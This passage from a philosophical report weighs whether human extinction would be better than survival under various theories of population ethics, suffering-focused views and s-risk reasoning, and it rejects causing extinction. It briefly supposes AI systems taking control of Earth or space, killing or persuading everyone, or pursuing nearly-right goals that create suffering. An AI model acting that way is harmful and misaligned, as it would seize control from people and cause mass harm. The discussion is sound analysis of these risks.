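That is far too confident, because the 66 million years come from a single case, and nobody would have been around to measure the interval if intelligence had failed to evolve. The chance that another intelligent species appears within a billion years is about 10% if the average wait is 10 billion years, and 63% if it is 1 billion. The evidence does not rule out any of these average waits, so if humans go extinct and the natural world survives, there is a serious possibility that total suffering is not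 bounded.

The chance would be much lower if AI systems stayed in control of the Earth, because they could prevent a rival species from developing. The same work acknowledges that extinction caused by advanced AI would arguably not allow a full recovery.

### Would aliens use the space that humans leave?

Aliens could also fill the gap, even if nothing on Earth did. Tomasik works through the consequences with invented units. Suppose that colonising the reachable part of the universe would cause 1 unit of suffering if aliens did it, but only 0.5 if beings with human values did. Human values might not stay in control of colonisation from Earth, however. If there is a 50% chance that rogue AI or some other uncaring force takes over and also causes 1 unit, the expected suffering is

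0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75

If humans die out and leave the space empty, the expected suffering there is P, the chance that aliens colonise it instead. With P at 10%, extinction would reduce expected suffering from 0.75 to 0.1. With P at 75%, extinction would make no difference. Tomasik thinks it is hard to justify a P above 75%, though he remains uncertain.

These calculations assume that humans are kinder than the average alien civilisation. Tomasik's reasons are that humans seem kinder than most animals and that people naturally approve of values like their own. The first is weak evidence, since other civilisations might also have evolved parental care and trade. The second is partly a reason to expect people to judge aliens harshly, whatever the aliens did. The calculations also don't apply if AI systems from Earth have already taken the space.

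The lack of visible aliens is a reason to keep P low. Even slow ships could cross the Milky Way in about 100 million years, and the galaxy is about 10 billion years old, so a spacefaring species would have had plenty of time to reach Earth. But astronomers have searched only a small part of the sky for signals, and the first such species may have appeared only recently.

The chances of alien colonisation and of a second intelligent species on Earth are probably linked. If Carter was right that intelligence almost never evolves, both are low. If Mills and colleagues are right, both could be much higher. But if planets like the Earth are rare, animals here might still have a good chance of producing another civilisation, even if the rest of the galaxy stayed empty.

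## Would a fixed amount of suffering make extinction better than survival?

Even if extinction meant a fixed amount of suffering, that alone would not make it better than survival. The fixed amount might be more than humanity would probably experience if it survived. And if survival did bring more suffering, it might also bring enough happiness to make up for it. Philosophers disagree most about whether happiness can make up for suffering at all.

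### Going extinct and being extinct

Dying is different from being dead, and philosophers draw a similar line between going extinct and being extinct. Almost all of them agree that going extinct would be bad if people suffered or died early. They disagree about being extinct, and their views fall into three groups:

- On equivalence views, it doesn't matter in itself that humanity no longer exists. Extinction is exactly as bad as the process that leads to it.
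- On further-loss views, extinction is also bad because the world loses things such as future happiness, art and science.
- On pro-extinctionist views, a world without people is better than a world with them, even if the process of getting there is terrible.

If a plague kills people one by one until nobody is left, each death makes things worse on all three views. After the last death, things get no worse on an equivalence view and suddenly get much worse on a further-loss view. On a pro-extinctionist view they improve, though not necessarily by enough to make up for the deaths.

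Derek Parfit gave the best-known example of a further-loss view. He compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone, and thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war. In the 19th century, Henry Sidgwick wrote that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes", although he saw nothing wrong with one person's celibacy. Fanciullo, in *Why prevent human extinction?*, describes recent arguments that extinction would also be a loss because humanity's existence has a value of its own, apart from the welfare of future people.

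David Benatar, a prominent pro-extinctionist, argues that being born is always a harm. In his view, the absence of pain is good even if nobody enjoys it, but the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody misses out. But he accepts extinction only if it results from people choosing not to have children.

The table applies the three kinds of view to extinction caused by AI.

| What an AI system does | Equivalence view | Further-loss view | Pro-extinctionist view |
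|---|---|---|---|
| Persuades everyone, with honest arguments, not to have children | Not bad | Very bad | Better than survival |
| Kills everyone violently | Very bad | Even worse, because of the further losses | Very bad process, better world afterwards |
| Kills everyone instantly and painlessly | Bad if death harms the person who dies | Very bad | Most would still condemn the killing |

These verdicts assume that the AI system itself has no moral value. Greaves and MacAskill use "human" to include non-biological descendants whose moral status is at least comparable to ours. If AI systems counted as such descendants, they could kill every member of our species without causing human extinction under this definition. If these AI successors could suffer, pro-extinctionists who want suffering to end would have little reason to welcome them.

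### What should we compare?

Comparing two futures requires an axiology, a theory of what makes one outcome better than another. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, compares possible worlds that share a past but differ in whether humans die out by a certain date. These worlds contain the same past suffering, so on most axiologies it doesn't affect which is better. Suppose the past contains 100 units of suffering, extinction would add 10 and survival would add 30. The totals are 110 and 130, and the difference would still be 20 if the past contained a million units.

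Past suffering cannot change, so whether extinction would be better depends on future suffering and, on most theories, future happiness. The table shows when extinction would be better according to five theories of population ethics, leaving aside the harm done in going extinct.

| Theory | What counts | When extinction would be better |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | Happiness minus suffering, added up over all lives | If future lives contain more suffering than happiness overall |
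| Critical-level utilitarianism | The amount by which each life is above or below a set positive level | If future lives are below that level on average, even if they are worth living |
| Average utilitarianism | The average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives | If future lives are worse on average than past ones |
| Procreation asymmetry | Adding miserable lives is bad, but adding happy ones is neutral | Disputed |
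| Negative utilitarianism | Suffering only | If survival adds more suffering than it prevents |

Average utilitarianism is the exception to the rule that past lives don't affect the comparison between extinction and survival. If everyone so far had lived in agony, adding people in slightly milder agony would raise the average and so count as an improvement. Many philosophers reject the theory for this reason.

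Many people think it would be wrong to have a child who was certain to be miserable, but not wrong to decide against having a happy one. This view, called the procreation asymmetry, seems to favour extinction, because any long future will include some miserable people, and the happy ones apparently cannot make up for them.

Mogensen argues that the asymmetry does not support this conclusion. Calling the addition of a happy person "neutral" could mean that it is worth exactly zero, in which case a billion happy people cannot offset even one miserable person. It could also mean that the worlds with and without the happy person are hard to rank, like two very different careers, where a small pay rise in one doesn't settle which is better. Likewise, a future with a billion happy people and one miserable person might be neither better nor worse than extinction.

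### Would survival do more good than harm?

Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) make the main case for optimism in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. They add up welfare across all beings and count each additional happy life as good. They also assume that most of what matters lies in futures where humans or their descendants settle space, because those futures contain by far the most beings.

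They first imagine today's world spreading to other planets, with its people, farmed animals and wild animals. In their model, the outcome is good overall if each animal counts in proportion to its number of neurons, but bad if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. A person has about 86 billion neurons and a honeybee about a million, so one person counts as much as about 86,000 bees under the first rule but only about 290 under the second. The second rule therefore gives much more weight to small wild animals, many of which live briefly and die painfully.

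Brauner and Grosse-Holz are more persuaded by an argument about what future agents will want. Those agents may share the values we would hold after careful reflection, or they may care about things that seem neutral to us. They are unlikely to value exactly what we think is bad, since few people want suffering for its own sake. Powerful agents will therefore probably put far more effort into creating happiness than misery.

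Future agents could still cause a lot of suffering as a side effect, as people do in factory farming. Suppose they spend 1% of their resources on deliberately creating happy minds and the other 99% on projects that accidentally cause suffering. Spending all their resources on the first would create 1,000 units of happiness, while spending them all on the second would cause 1 unit of suffering. In this invented case, the split produces 10 units of happiness and 0.99 units of suffering, so happiness outweighs suffering even though the agents devote few resources to it.

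A longtermist critique of their article questions whether happiness would be so easy to produce. Many people think a good life requires things besides pleasure, such as friendship, freedom and contact with reality. A world of intense but mindless pleasure may therefore not be very good, while a world containing only intense pain would still be terrible. If meeting these conditions cut the 1,000 units in the example to 50, the happiness would be only 0.5 units, less than the suffering.

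The critique also points out that well-meaning people might spread wildlife to other planets, or create it in simulations, because they find it beautiful. Even a one-in-a-million chance of filling a million planets with animals like Earth's adds, on average, as much wild-animal suffering as one more Earth.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz reply to pessimists that if humans died out, aliens, another species from Earth or uncontrolled AI might settle space instead, and would probably be worse by human standards. Someone who expects human settlement to be bad should still prefer it if

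p × x > 1

where p is the chance that others settle the space and x is how many times worse they would be. If p is 20%, the others must be more than five times worse. Nobody has good evidence that they would be, and they might also start millions of years later and reach less of the universe. The argument is strongest for extinction caused by AI, because p could then be close to 1.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that the value of reducing extinction risk ranges from neutral on some views to extremely positive on others. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction*, another response to their article, describes key uncertainties about this conclusion and why the expected value could be negative.

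### Three possible futures

To see where the two sides disagree, suppose humanity's survival leads to one of three futures. The numbers are invented and measure how much better or worse each future is than extinction, so the fixed amount of suffering that extinction would leave behind counts as zero.

| Future | Probability | Happiness added | Suffering added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 50% | 1,000 | 20 |
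| Middling | 40% | 100 | 100 |
| Terrible | 10% | 0 | 1,000 |
| Average, weighted by probability | | 540 | 150 |

Let w be the number of units of happiness needed to make up for one unit of suffering. Survival is better if 540 is greater than 150w, which means w is below 3.6. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls w a "normative exchange rate" and states the general rule that reducing extinction risk is good only if the expected ratio of happiness to suffering is greater than w.

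Whether extinction is better than survival also depends on how likely the terrible future is. The next table shows how high that probability can be before extinction becomes better, if the probabilities of the good and middling futures stay in the same proportion to each other.

| Weight on suffering (w) | Survival is better if the terrible future is less likely than |
|---|---|
| 1 | 35% |
| 3 | 13% |
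| 10 | 0.4% |
| 100 | Never better |

With a weight of 1 or 3 on suffering, people can answer the question by studying how likely the terrible future is, but with a weight of 100 that probability no longer matters. Even the good future is then bad, because its 20 units of suffering count for 2,000 and its happiness for only 1,000.

Estimates of the real ratio vary enormously. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, some notable effective altruists have put it at a million to one, which the centre thinks is far too high. One suffering-focused analysis of the long-term future suggests that people would start to favour preventing bad futures over creating good ones if they gave extreme suffering very roughly 100 to 1,000 times the weight of extreme happiness. But suffering and happiness have no agreed units, so two people who both use a weight of 100 may mean different things.

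Survival could also reduce suffering. If people in the good future relieved 400 units of wild-animal suffering instead of adding 20, survival would lower expected suffering by 60 units, and even someone who cared only about suffering would prefer it. Whether survival raises or lowers expected suffering depends on the size of the possible increases and decreases as well as their probabilities, so Tomasik's estimate that space colonisation has about a 70% chance of causing more suffering than it prevents does not settle the question.

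Fixing the amount of suffering could matter in itself to someone who dislikes risk. In the original example with a weight of 1, the three futures are worth 980, 0 and −1,000, for an average of 390. A risk-averse person might start from the worst outcome and give less than full weight to the chance of doing better. There is a 90% chance of doing at least 1,000 units better than the worst, and a 50% chance of doing another 980 better. If the person cubes these probabilities, survival is worth

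−1,000 + 0.9³ × 1,000 + 0.5³ × 980 ≈ −149

Extinction, valued at zero, now looks better, even though happiness and suffering still count equally. If the person squares the probabilities instead, survival is worth 55 and remains better. Pettigrew has argued that enough aversion to risk can turn the usual longtermist argument into one for hastening extinction. But extinction is also risky if AI successors or another species might cause suffering afterwards.

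### Views that give suffering priority

On the mildest suffering-focused views, suffering counts for somewhat more than happiness. On others, no amount of happiness can make up for suffering above a certain intensity. On the most extreme, negative utilitarianism, happiness does not count at all.

These views avoid a troubling consequence of simply adding everything up, which philosophers call the very repugnant conclusion. Compare a world of 10 billion people who never suffer and have 100 units of happiness each with a second world in which 100 billion people live in agony, at −100 each, while 100 trillion others have lives barely worth living, at +1 each. The totals are

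First world: 10 billion × 100 = 1 trillion

Second world: 100 trillion × 1 − 100 billion × 100 = 90 trillion

According to total utilitarianism, the second world is 90 times as good. Many people find that very hard to believe. Giving suffering a larger but finite weight only raises the number of barely happy people needed, so only a stronger view avoids the conclusion altogether.

Stronger views hold that no amount of happiness can outweigh one moment of extreme agony. This has the strange implication that a dull world without agony is better than a near-paradise with a one-in-a-trillion chance of a single such moment. Supporters reply that tiny probabilities cause trouble for other theories too, since those theories can let a tiny chance of astronomical happiness outweigh almost certain misery.

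Critics often say that people who put suffering first have failed to imagine how much happiness a huge future could hold. Magnus Vinding, who defends suffering-focused ethics in a 2020 book, points to biases in the other direction. Evolution would favour people who think life is worth living whether or not it is, and people may avoid gloomy views because they don't want to seem ungrateful. Both sides are probably biased, so pointing to biases can't settle the disagreement.

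Baumann observes that people who want to reduce suffering tend to prefer lower technological capability. In the model of civilisation at the start of this report, lower capability limits how much suffering anyone could cause, and extinction without successors is the extreme case of low capability. But low capability also prevents people from helping wild animals, so the preference is strongest among people who doubt that powerful future agents would be kind.

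Under this preference, the value of preventing extinction depends on its cause. A nuclear war or pandemic that killed everyone would also remove the chance that people would spread suffering through space. An AI takeover might instead give control of space to systems indifferent to suffering. According to the same suffering-focused analysis, work on AI safety is therefore probably good, but work on preventing other causes of extinction is much more doubtful. Making recovery from a collapse more likely might even increase expected suffering, according to the analysis, although this is hard to assess.

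### The world-destruction objection

In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could kill everyone instantly and painlessly. If preventing suffering is all that matters, the ruler apparently ought to use it, because it would prevent all future human suffering. Many philosophers consider this a decisive objection to negative utilitarianism.

Simon Knutsson replies that classical utilitarianism, which gives happiness and suffering equal weight, faces a similar objection. Suppose 8 billion people can each expect another 50 units of happiness, for a total of 400 billion. Somebody could kill them painlessly and use the same resources to support 20 billion new beings with 50 units each, for a total of a trillion. If only the total matters, that person should kill and replace them. Advanced AI might make this case more realistic, since computers might be able to run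 large numbers of happy minds with few resources.

Classical utilitarianism would justify killing everyone only if a happier population replaced them, while negative utilitarianism would justify it without any replacement. Negative utilitarianism also favours an empty world over a paradise in which one person has a single headache, which classical utilitarianism does not. The headache would matter less on views that give priority only to severe suffering. Still, Knutsson's reply shows that both theories can justify killing everyone partly because they judge acts only by their results.

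### Why people who hold these views reject causing extinction

Believing that extinction would be better than survival does not commit anyone to bringing it about by whatever means necessary. Someone may think a city would be better with fewer cars and still have no right to destroy their neighbours' cars. Killing 8 billion people against their will would violate their rights, and most pro-extinctionists reject it. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, for example, asks people to stop having children but opposes any method that would cause suffering or shorten lives. A few fringe groups have called for mass killing, but they do not represent pro-extinctionists in general.

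People who put suffering first also have reason to doubt their own judgement. Population ethics is one of the most disputed areas of philosophy, and if they were wrong, extinction could not be undone. If humanity survives, later generations may know more and could decide not to settle space.

This "option value" is probably modest. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that agents wise and kind enough to give up a bad future would probably have made the future fairly good, while cruel or indifferent agents would not give it up. In their model, option value added only 0.07 when the 90% range for the value of the future ran from −0.9 to 0.9. Uncertainty about ethics is therefore a stronger reason not to cause extinction than to make preventing it the top priority.

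An attempt to cause extinction would also probably fail and leave a worse world. The suffering-focused analysis mentioned above estimates that a large nuclear or biological catastrophe would have an 80–90% chance of only delaying space colonisation. Suppose that the chance is 85% and that a recovered civilisation could be expected to cause k times as much suffering as ours. The catastrophe would then increase expected future suffering if

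0.85 × k > 1

This is true if k is above about 1.18. A civilisation that had rebuilt after mass killing, with harsher values and less trust between countries, could easily be 18% worse. The calculation also leaves out the suffering in the catastrophe itself. Rozendal (2019) argues similarly in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term* that reducing extinction risk could be good even if the future would be worse than extinction, because the same work also prevents catastrophes that people survive.

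Even without violence, working against humanity's survival would turn almost everyone against the cause of reducing suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk recommends compromise instead. It gives the example of an event that would create 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already has 10³⁵ happy ones, or one unhappy being for every 10 billion happy ones. That event would be an s-risk, but ending humanity would be an extremely wasteful way to prevent it. People who want a large, happy future would also have good reason to help prevent the event.

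Much of the work that could prevent s-risks appeals to both sides. Governments could slow an AI arms race, and the public could take the suffering of animals and possible digital minds more seriously. AI developers could build systems that people can correct and that fail in less harmful ways. Avoiding the worst failures may take special care, because an AI system with almost the right goals could pose a greater s-risk than one with unrelated goals. For example, a system that tried to create as many happy minds as possible might create the minds but fail to make them happy.
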